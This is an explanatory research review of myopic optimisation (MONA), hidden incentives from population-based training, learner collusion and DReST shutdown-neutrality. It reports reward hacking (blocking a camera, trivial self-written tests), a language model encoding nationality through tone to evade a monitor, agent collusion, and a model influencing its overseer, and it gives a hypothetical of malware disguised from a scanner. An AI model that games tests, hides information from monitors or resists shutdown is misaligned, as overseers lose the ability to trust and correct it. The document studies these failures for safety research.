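Hacking starts at M = 12, even though the hack takes 14 moves, because the honest solution and the hack share their first two moves. An agent with M = 12 starts on the honest solution. After two moves, the hack needs only 12 more, which fits inside the agent's window, so it changes its plan and goes to fetch B. This is a small example of the accidental hack that Farquhar and colleagues warn about.

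Other starting positions have different thresholds. The two boxes always start away from the edges, so they can occupy the four middle cells in six ways, and the agent's starting position also varies. A chart that pools all the starting positions will therefore show hacking becoming gradually more common as M rises, although each position has a sharp threshold.

### What moves the boundaries

A safe window exists in Camera Dropbox because cheating takes longer than doing the job and gives more reward only at the end. If the quickest hack took less time than the honest solution, an agent without approval would reach the hack first as its horizon grew, and no value of M would give the intended behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues tested how the window moves when they change the overseer or the world.

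Farquhar and colleagues first made the approval scores less accurate by adding random errors with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. A step towards the goal usually leaves the agent only 0.02 better off than a step away from it, because the wrong step wastes one move and undoing it takes another. An error of 0.3 is 15 times that difference, so a one-step agent will often go the wrong way. A longer horizon helps because the agent can then take into account the real reward of 1 for delivering a box, which can outweigh the errors. The agent needed a longer horizon to perform well as the errors grew, but even with large errors some horizons gave strong performance without any hacking.

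An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to do the job, but it avoided hacking better than the agent with the noisiest approval. This is probably because an agent that compares many future positions tends to choose one that the overseer has overrated, and some of those positions lie on the way to a hack. A bad overseer can therefore be less safe than none, although it may help the agent get something done.

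A larger grid lengthened both the honest solution and the hack. Both boundaries moved to longer horizons, and the pattern stayed the same.

In the most useful variation, Farquhar and colleagues made cheating harder without changing the basic task. They replaced the two solid boxes with four partly transparent ones, so that the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it hacked. This supports the explanation that the upper boundary depends on the length of the hack. Farquhar and colleagues knew the hack because they had built it, but the designer of a real task would have trouble finding the boundary, because they would have to know the length of the shortest hack, including hacks nobody has thought of.

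A designer could not find the boundary by trial and error either, without some independent way to recognise hacking. In the worked example, measured reward rises from 0.96 to 1.86 when M passes the boundary, so a designer who tuned M for the highest measured reward would choose a horizon at which the agent hacks. Testing downwards from a long horizon is also unreliable, because a safe result at one horizon doesn't guarantee safety at shorter ones.

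The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. If a designer let the agent choose 14 moves at once, the whole hack would fit inside one step, and M = 1 would not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep steps safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They say this could be a severe restriction for a very capable agent, and nobody knows how small the steps would need to be.

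### Neural networks in the same gridworld

Value iteration computes what an exact planner would do. To test whether training produces the same behaviour, Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common method that makes a network more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. For MONA, they recorded the agent's episodes as usual, split them into one-step episodes, and added the approval score to each step's reward. Splitting the episodes prevented PPO from reinforcing an action based on later rewards.

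Over ten trials of each method, ordinary PPO converged on blocking the camera and MONA converged on delivering one box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the final rates from data DeepMind released. The ordinary PPO agents hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agents never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath reran the value-iteration experiment but not these full-length PPO runs, so the percentages describe DeepMind's original runs and are not an independent replication.

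These agents could have avoided hacking only because approval steered them towards the honest solution from the start, so they never tried the hack and couldn't learn to repeat it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran MONA on a network that already hacked every time. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a fresh network needed. They published the best of three runs and report that the other two looked similar. This is stronger evidence about incentives than the runs from scratch, because the agent was already getting the full reward for hacking when MONA training began. But the approval scores came from the perfect overseer, so the result does not show that a mediocre one could remove an established hack.

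### Two-step tasks for language models

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two tasks with only two steps each, so the horizon M could only be 1 or 2. In ordinary training (M = 2), the reward for the later step also reinforces the earlier one, while with M = 1 each step is reinforced only by its own reward. Both methods used the same rewards, and the reward for the earlier step served as approval.

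In the test-writing task, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code that has to pass those tests. The model earns reward for valid and correct tests, but not for thorough ones, so it can make the coding step easier by writing trivial tests. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer. They believe this also affected what it tried during training.

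After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training consistently cheated. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list each time, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Because of a small penalty for long code, this scored slightly higher than sorting properly. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary model on its own tests, but higher on a separate set of good tests that neither model had seen. The pattern held over ten runs of each method.

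MONA did not stop the model from cheating within a step. The model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, though the penalty for long code in the end outweighed the reward for doing this.

The loan task tests whether a model will pass hidden information to itself. The model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicts the correct decision, whereas comparing income with expenses gives the right answer 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

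The model under ordinary training scored well above that level while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh teacher, whom the invented data favoured, had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English teacher's expenses were "leaving very little disposable income", although their finances were identical. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. MONA scored about as high as a model can without using nationality.

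An accident during the experiments casts doubt on the obvious explanation that the monitor taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the experimenters reversed the sign of the monitor's score and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still kept nationality out of its summaries and conveyed it through tone. The experimenters suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency shaped what it learned.

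The researchers also tested whether the hack needed both steps by giving the model's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and comparing its decisions with the trained model's. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy could use the hints about as well as the trained model, so the hack needed little coordination between the two steps. Later, the trained model got better at reading its own hints while the copy got worse. By then the hack did depend on training the two steps together, which MONA is meant to prevent.

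### An auction with no hack to prevent

Another experiment with language models was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private limit on what it should pay. The winner of each auction earned the difference between its limit and the price. By design, each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions. Agents that planned over the whole series could take turns, letting the one with the higher limit win for a penny. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to produce this collusion and MONA to prevent it, because a MONA agent learned from only one auction at a time.

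Under MONA, the agents bid up to their limits, as predicted. Under ordinary training, they tried several ways of colluding, including opening bids of 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal a high or low limit, but they never settled on any of them and also ended up bidding to their limits. An experiment on myopia needs a far-sighted control that misbehaves. Since the far-sighted agents here didn't collude, the good behaviour of the short-sighted ones isn't evidence about the effect of horizon length. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the failure to collude to the training set-up, in which two agents were learning at once over much longer episodes.

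### When the overseer has to learn

Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox, which had access to the value of every position, with one trained on examples. The new overseer used two simple classifiers that took the time, the position and the agent's action as inputs. One predicted the probability that the agent would behave as intended, and the other the probability that it would hack. The approval score was the difference between the two predictions. Heath trained agents with horizons of 1 and 4, using overseers trained on 512 or 2,048 examples.

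None of these agents hacked as heavily as ordinary PPO. The best of them, with a horizon of 1, never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. It must have failed in the other 88% or so.

This result is hard to interpret mainly because the training was so short. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, enough for about 30 full-length episodes, while the DeepMind runs lasted about a million steps. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach it anything.

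The agent's average return of −0.363 also suggests that it lacked the skill to hack. A failed episode that runs for all 50 steps loses 0.5. If every failure was like this, the successful episodes must have averaged a return of about 0.65, which means that the agent took about 35 steps to deliver a box, compared with 4 in the worked example. Such an agent is probably finding the hole largely by chance, and it would almost never complete a 14-move hack that way. The absence of hacking is therefore very weak evidence that the learned overseer is safe.

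The comparison between horizons of 1 and 4 is also of limited use. In the worked example, an agent starts to hack at M = 12, so both horizons would be too short for the hack even without approval. Testing whether learned approval moves the upper boundary would require horizons on either side of it.

Longer training would help to distinguish safety from incapacity. If the agent learned to do the job and still didn't hack, that would be some evidence that the learned overseer works. The early result would have been misleading if hacking appeared as the agent became more competent. Heath proposes runs of about a million steps for this reason. Starting from a network that always hacks, as Farquhar and colleagues did, would also be a useful test, because a good overseer would remove the hack and one too weak to teach the agent anything would leave it in place. Heath ran most configurations only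 once, so the percentages could change noticeably if the runs were repeated.

### What a short horizon costs

Even with a perfect optimiser, a short-sighted agent will usually collect less measured reward than a far-sighted one, because it is not trying to maximise the total. How much this matters depends on whether the reward measures what the designer wants. In the test-writing task, the reward was flawed, and the model with the lower measured score wrote better code. In the loan task, MONA did not collect the extra reward from using nationality, which the designers did not want it to have.

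When the reward is accurate, losing reward means doing worse at the intended task. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Winning at Go is a perfectly specified goal, so a far-sighted program had no flawed reward to exploit and could find a strategy that nobody understood. An overseer who scored each move in advance would probably have rejected this one, and a MONA agent has no incentive to pursue a plan whose value the overseer can't see.

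A commenter discussing Farquhar and colleagues' post about the method worried that an agent trained this way to use a computer would learn actions that impressed its judges but achieved nothing. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, thought a weak agent was more likely to be inefficient than useless. It might click the wrong link because the overseer wasn't paying attention, but the overseer would see the mistake in the history and approve of going back. Shah took no position on how such an agent would compare with one trained on results.

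The experiments show little about MONA's drawbacks in ordinary work, because Farquhar and colleagues chose tasks in which cheating earned high reward and was easy to see. On a task with a sound reward and no tempting hack, MONA would have the same drawbacks and much less benefit. In 2025, the researchers advised against using it on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

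They expect that advice to become less reliable as agents improve, particularly if developers use the monitor's verdict as a training signal. In one example, an agent trained to make money on a computer discovers that it can send out malicious software, which a scanner detects. Ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the code to avoid detection. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this unless compressing the code looked useful to the overseer in advance. They therefore think a short horizon could be worth its drawbacks even for weaker systems, if a developer can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to detect them all.

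## Whether repeated episodes bring long-horizon behaviour back

Camera Dropbox resets after every episode, so an agent's actions in one episode cannot change its environment in the next. Many learning systems have no such reset. A news service that keeps retraining its recommender has the same readers from day to day, and yesterday's recommendations affect what they click today. A learner with a one-step horizon has no incentive to exploit this, but the process that trains it may still select for learners that do.

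In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when repeated episodes bring long-horizon behaviour back. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance, and "hidden" if the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 ought to hide every incentive to prepare for the future. They kept their experiments, which they call "unit tests", very simple so that a learner would be unlikely to miss an incentive merely through lack of ability.

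### A dilemma against an earlier self

In the main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. At every step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before.

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, whatever it did last time. A planner therefore cooperates when γ is above 0.5, or when its hard horizon M is at least 2. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, even though this earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation would earn 0. An agent fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

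The agent cannot observe its previous choice, and its whole policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic method that strengthens each action according to the reward that follows, here only the immediate one. Agents trained this way almost never learned to cooperate. As long as the policy stays the same, the agent's present choice is independent of its last one, so the bonus for having cooperated follows both actions equally often and favours neither. The only remaining difference is the 0.5 lost by cooperating, so training moves the agent towards defection.

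The same kind of training has a similar effect on a language model. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average result against the other 15. With their payoffs, a defecting answer scores 17/15 more than a cooperating one, however many of the 16 cooperate. Training therefore favours defection, even though the answers would all score higher if all 16 cooperated than if all 16 defected. Before training, the model never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational. Afterwards, it agreed 18 times out of 20.

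### Copying the best learners

Population-based training trains many learners in parallel and adds an outer loop that scores them every T steps. The loop overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues scored learners by their reward on the last step of each interval and left the learners' own γ at 0.

With this outer loop, the learners often cooperated. The experimenters tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and cooperation required a large enough population and a short enough interval between outer-loop interventions. The inner loop moves learners towards defection, and shorter intervals let the outer loop counteract this more often. Larger populations are more likely to contain a very cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. The learners' starting policies were random, and we calculate from their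 distribution that the most cooperative learner typically starts with about an 82% chance of cooperating in a population of 10, and about 96% in a population of 1,000.

Cooperation appeared even at T = 1, when the outer loop used only one step's reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example in which five learners always cooperate until learner A switches to defecting. They assume the inner loop is off, so only copying can change a policy. The table continues their example until defection dies out.

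| Step | Learner A | Learner B | Other three | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 0.5 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | A replaces B |
| 2 | defects, −0.5 | defects, 0.5 | cooperate, 0 | B replaces A |
| 3 | defects, −0.5 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces A |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces A |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces B |
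| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces B |

Copying replaces a learner's policy but leaves its environment unchanged, so a new defector benefits once from the cooperation that came before it. After that, it suffers from its own defection and scores below the cooperators. The outer loop favours cooperation, even though it never adds up rewards over time, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step.

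With T = 1, an established group of cooperators can resist defection, but cooperation cannot spread from a lone cooperator. If all five learners defected and one switched to cooperating, it would score −1 on its first step, and the outer loop would replace it immediately.

### An outer loop with a longer view

Population-based training could therefore produce cooperation either by evaluating learners over a longer period or through the correlation between their past and present choices. Krueger and colleagues ran a separate control for each possibility.

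The first control replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the last T steps. The inner loop still had γ = 0. Cooperation appeared only when T was above 1.

Over an interval of T steps, always cooperating loses T/2 compared with always defecting but gains 1 on every step except the first, for a net gain of T/2 − 1. The net gain is −0.5 when T = 1, 0 when T = 2, and 4 when T = 10. An outer loop that adds up rewards can therefore restore the long-term incentive that γ = 0 removed from the inner loop.

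Population-based training controls what learners do unusually directly, because it copies their learned parameters as well as their settings, many times in one run. An outer loop that only chose a learning rate could still influence behaviour, but less directly. The experiments do not show how much cooperation such ordinary tuning would produce.

### Correlation without foresight

The second control used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With γ = 0, the estimate is the average immediate reward that has followed the action. The agent chose at random 10% of the time, so it took the lower-rated action on about one step in 20.

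If the agent's previous choice were equally likely to be either action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its previous choice, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −0.5. Cooperation then has the higher average, although defecting always earns more at that moment.

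Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, and started it as if it had just cooperated. For example, suppose the average for cooperating starts at 0 and the first random defection comes at step 21.

| Step | Choice | Reward | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | cooperate | 0 each | 0 | −0.5 |
| 21 | defect, at random | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
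| 22 | cooperate, after a tie | −1 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 23 | defect | 0.5 | −0.048 | 0.167 |
| 24 | defect | −0.5 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 25 | defect | −0.5 | −0.048 | −0.1 |
| 26 | cooperate | −1 | −0.091 | −0.1 |
| 27 | cooperate | 0 | −0.087 | −0.1 |

The first defection brings a high reward and leads the agent to defect more, but repeated defection lowers the average reward for defecting until the agent goes back to cooperating. The average for cooperating doesn't fall far when the agent gets −1, because it includes 20 earlier rewards of 0.

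The outcome depends heavily on luck. If the first random defection came at step 3, a single reward of −1 would lower the average reward for cooperating to −0.33, and a second would lower it to −0.5. The average for defecting can never fall that low, because it includes some rewards of 0.5. From then on, the agent would cooperate almost only by accident.

The experiments show the same split. In the five runs that Krueger and colleagues feature in their main results, three agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Over all 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated, so the featured runs overstate how common cooperation was. In the cooperating agents, the averages for cooperating and defecting both stayed close to −0.07. In the others, they settled at about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but without the artificial memory and the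 chosen starting point, every agent learned to defect.

The result is fragile, but it shows that an agent can appear to invest in its future while giving no weight to future reward. A planner cooperates in this test only if it values later reward, but a learner may cooperate because it has mistaken a correlation for an effect of its action. An experimenter who finds instrumental-looking behaviour at γ = 0 therefore needs to check how the agent estimates its rewards before concluding that it has a longer horizon.

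### Learners that play each other

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a closely related effect in two Q-learners with no memory of past play. Each learner has two dollars and decides whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool multiplies the money by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the learners split the result equally. Keeping the money earns a learner 2 − g more, whatever the other does. Yet for large values of g, the simulated learners cooperated most of the time, with occasional bursts of defection.

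During a period of cooperation, each learner finds that defecting pays well and starts to do it. The other soon follows, and both then learn that defecting pays badly. Since they now rarely cooperate, their high estimates of cooperation stay out of date, and these draw them back. For learners that start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such cycles are possible only if the share of random choices is below

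1 − √((2 − g)/g)

This is 67% for g = 1.8 and 18% for g = 1.2. The formula, which comes from a continuous-time approximation, does not contain γ, so lowering γ from the 0.9 used in the simulations to 0 would not remove the cycles that the formula allows. Updating the estimates for both actions equally fast, including the action that the learner did not take, does remove them.

Discounting matters more when learners can respond to each other's past moves. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) reports a sweep of γ for Q-learners that set prices in a simulated market. A profit-based index of collusion rose from 0.20 at γ = 0.1, where play was close to competitive, to 0.65 at γ = 0.95. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the sellers were language models whose prompts stated their discount factor. Sellers with a factor of 0 settled on the competitive price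 in all ten runs, while those with 0.95 settled about 22% above it. Repeated play alone did not make the short-sighted sellers collude, although they had been instructed to be short-sighted rather than trained to be.

Even the high prices of far-sighted learners may not come from foresight. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) stopped the learning and examined the finished policies. They conclude that high prices last because the sellers never try the price cuts that would be profitable. This contradicts the usual explanation, that each seller learns to punish a rival's price cuts and so makes them unprofitable. When they paired sellers from separate training runs, coordination fell by 80%, so most of it was specific to the pair that had learned together.

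### Predictions and news readers

The problem extends beyond agents that maximise reward. In their other unit test, Krueger and colleagues used a learner that only makes predictions. At each step it predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so predicting 0 for both gives the smallest expected error. However, if it predicts above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the other number's whole variance from the expected squared error at the next step.

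With ordinary training, the learner reduced only its present error and passed the test. With population-based training and large populations, learners often gave the worse prediction, which made their next task easier. Both methods used the same loss function, so inspecting it would not have revealed the difference.

A larger simulation imitates a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict which article a reader will click. Readers become more interested in the type of article the recommender puts at the top, and they become more or less likely to return depending on how much that article interests them. The recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by learning what its readers like, changing what they like, or keeping the readers who are easiest to predict.

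Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training every 10 steps. Population-based training made the learners' recommendations accurate sooner, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

More accurate recommenders might change their readers more whatever the training method, so the methods are best compared at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at low accuracy, and more only when accuracy was above 60%. The experimenters suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. If so, a test on weak learners could miss it.

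The simulation is a crude model of real readers, and its designers built the drift into it. It shows that an outer loop can increase that drift, but not that real news services work this way. The results also required a mix of readers that was roughly even at the start and changed faster than the readers' interests did.

### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop next scores that learner. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner in that copy. The outer loop compares learners with each other, so cooperation helps a competitor.

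In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, in which up to 20% of choices were still cooperative. No Q-learning agent still cooperated most of the time.

In the news simulation, context swapping combined with population-based training had no significant effect on how fast or how far the readers changed. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the environment start with the same readers, but those readers then change differently in each copy, so a recommender that suits one audience may not suit the next. Krueger and colleagues conclude that context swapping is not appropriate for this simulation.

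The remedy therefore needs copies that stay similar and do not influence each other. A designer can arrange this in a simulation, but a real news service has only one population of readers. The sealed episodes in Boxed Myopic AI serve the same purpose without copies.

### Linking episodes on purpose

An outer loop that spans several episodes can also serve a safety purpose. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) deliberately link short episodes to train agents that have no preference about how long they run. Their method is called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens in a run until shutdown.

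The agent plays a series of "mini-episodes" in the same gridworld, collecting coins. In each one, it can press a button that delays its shutdown. The reward for a coin in mini-episode i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. N is the number of times it has already chosen that length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

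Suppose λ = 0.9 and there are two lengths. If the agent chose the long run in the first two mini-episodes, the formula multiplies its next reward by 0.90 for another long run and by 1.11 for a short one. The agent would do best by alternating, but it cannot remember its earlier choices or tell the mini-episodes apart, so it can vary its choice only by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy gives every length the same probability and collects as much as possible within whichever length it gets.

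"Neutrality" is how random the agent's choice of length is, on a scale from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the main gridworld, the agent is shut down after 4 steps, or after 8 if it presses the button. Agents with ordinary rewards almost always pressed it, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time.

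| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

These agents learned a single gridworld, but in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, compared with 0 for agents with ordinary rewards. They also scored higher for usefulness, at 0.74, compared with 0.67 for ordinary-reward agents under one training method and 0.64 under the other. The researchers suspect that acting randomly kept the DReST agents from memorising the training gridworlds.

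Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. On 1,000 test prompts, the model with ordinary rewards pressed the button every time. The DReST model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times.

The models then received 100 prompts in which influencing a human overseer would bring a higher expected reward but reduce oversight. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. That is a large reduction, but a model that had learned to choose between two options at random would be expected to score about the same as the DReST model, so the result is weak evidence that the DReST model would allow shutdown.

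The argument that neutral agents would allow shutdown also depends on how they act when the length of a run is uncertain. In the real world, an agent usually chooses between actions that make a longer run more or less likely, not between fixed lengths. Thornley and colleagues argue that a neutral agent would not give anything up to change those odds. An agent that did so would be like a person who decides to make a choice by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They call this argument somewhat speculative, and Cullen and colleagues leave testing it to future work.

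DReST trains an agent to have no preference about how long a run lasts, but unlike a short-sighted agent, it can still value later rewards highly within a run of any given length. Thornley and colleagues kept γ at 0.95 in their main experiments. They doubt a related proposal, in which an agent wants to shut down after a set time, because there may be no time that is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. A short horizon has the same problem, which DReST avoids.

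Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality sacrifices a lot, and that "usefulness" here ignores everything an agent could have gained by running longer. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run one worth 4, a neutral agent collects 3 on average while an ordinary agent collects 4. If the long run's coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100, and the gap keeps growing without limit as that coin's value rises. Thornley and colleagues expect neutral agents to do better than this in practice, because such agents would act as if they could not affect when shutdown comes and would work effectively in the meantime.

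Neutrality also addresses only one kind of instrumental behaviour, which is trying to change how long the agent runs. A neutral agent may still have a reason to gather resources or tamper with a sensor if that brings more reward within a run of the same length. A short enough horizon would remove that reason too.

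## Whether the environment can stand in for foresight

Population-based training restored long-horizon behaviour by selecting among learners. Without such selection, a short-sighted agent can still act like a far-sighted one if its environment supplies the foresight. Its immediate reward may already include an estimate of the future, its overseer may score each action by its observed outcome, or earlier agents may have left half-finished work for it to continue.

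### Immediate rewards that include future value

A one-step learner whose approval comes from an optimal expert acts optimally itself. Farquhar and colleagues call such approval ideal, and their proof is short. Let V*(s) be the highest discounted reward that an agent could collect from state s onwards. If r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and s′ is the state it leads to, then

V*(s) = the highest available value of r(s, a) + γ × V*(s′)

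An action is optimal for a far-sighted agent exactly when it reaches this highest value. Now suppose that the approval for each action equals γ × V*(s′). An agent with M = 1 chooses the action with the highest sum of reward and approval, which is the same expression. It therefore makes an optimal choice in every state, which proves the theorem. (If chance affects the next state, V*(s′) is an average.)

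The theorem holds for any reward function, including a flawed one. If the overseer in Camera Dropbox had calculated its approval scores from the measured reward instead of the intended one, the one-step agent would have blocked the camera whenever a far-sighted agent would.

Ideal approval is closely related to reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to speed up learning. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) include an early failure. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such failures. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each reward

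F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Riding away now loses potential, and riding back regains it. Whatever the agent does over an endless run, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so a far-sighted agent's best policy stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, although no policy gains by looping forever.

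A short-sighted agent counts only those first few steps, so the guarantee does not apply to it. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) analyse runs that stop after H steps. Shaping then adds γ^H × Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀) to the return, an amount that depends on where the agent ends up. With H = 1 and Φ = V*, the part that depends on the action is γ × V*(s′), which is the ideal approval in the theorem. This shaping therefore gives a one-step agent the far-sighted policy, although it leaves a far-sighted agent's policy unchanged.

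Shaping can even make a short-sighted agent gather resources that a far-sighted one would ignore. Suppose a warehouse robot can either pack a box for a reward of 1 or pick up one of ten spare batteries, which it will never need. Its designer assumes that batteries are useful, sets the potential to 2 for each battery the robot holds, and calculates F with a discount factor of 0.9. The first battery gives an immediate shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a robot with γ = 0 picks it up instead of packing a box. Picking up each further battery also yields 0.8 more than packing a box, so the robot collects all ten without any plan for using them. A robot with γ = 0.9 ignores the batteries, because packing boxes forever is worth 10 and picking up a battery first is worth 9.

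If an experimenter swept the robot's own γ and left the shaping rewards unchanged, the robot would hoard batteries below γ = 0.8 and ignore them above it, the reverse of the usual pattern. If the experimenter recalculated F for each γ, the robot would never collect a battery. At γ = 0, for example, F is −Φ(s), which is the same for every action. Experimenters therefore have to state which discount factor the shaping uses, and repeat each run with shaping and approval removed. Canonaco and colleagues also give a horizon beyond which shaping cannot change the best policy. With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1, potentials of at most 10 and a gap of 1 between the best and second-best policies, a horizon of 29 steps is enough.

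### Prices between short-lived agents

A market can produce similar rewards without an overseer who calculates V*. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces a family of learning systems built on this idea, including the "Hayek machine". In a version that *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes, each agent can perform only one action, and the agents bid for the right to act. The winner "owns" the world, pays its bid to the previous owner, and acts.

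Suppose a job takes three steps and only the last brings a reward, of 10. An agent that can do the last step will bid up to 10 for the right to act on the world. An agent that can do the second step can expect to sell that right for nearly 10, so it will bid nearly as much, and the same reasoning applies to the first. Together the agents finish the job without any of them planning it, since each considers only one purchase, one action and one sale.

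*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a general version for an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. When duplicate agents bid, there is an equilibrium in which each agent bids the full long-run value of its action, so the winning action is the one a far-sighted planner would choose. The proof does not guarantee that learning agents will reach this equilibrium. The sale must also fall within the agent's horizon, because an agent with M = 1 ignores a payment that arrives one step after the action.

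An experimenter can test whether prices are standing in for foresight by running the same agents with payments between them blocked. If a multi-step behaviour disappears, it depended on the prices.

### Approval computed from outcomes

In the two-step loan task, MONA stopped the model from passing an applicant's nationality to itself through its summary. The reward for the summary did not depend on the decision in that setup, but Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version in which it did. A frozen model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval score. The frozen model did not learn, so the trained model had no incentive to coordinate with its own later self.

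The multi-step hack still returned, with the trained model again hinting at nationality through tone and so influencing the frozen model's decisions. Swapping the nationalities on the applications confirmed the effect. The horizon was still one step, but the approval score now depended on a later event, which the one-step theorem's conditions rule out.

Another of their measurements suggests why slanted summaries brought more reward. When the frozen model made decisions from the neutral summaries of a MONA-trained model, it earned only about half as much reward as the trained model earned from its own decisions. A summary that hinted at the right answer could therefore make up for the frozen model's poor decision-making.

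Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| | How the overseer scores an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans the overseer could not carry out |
| 2 | Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge it |
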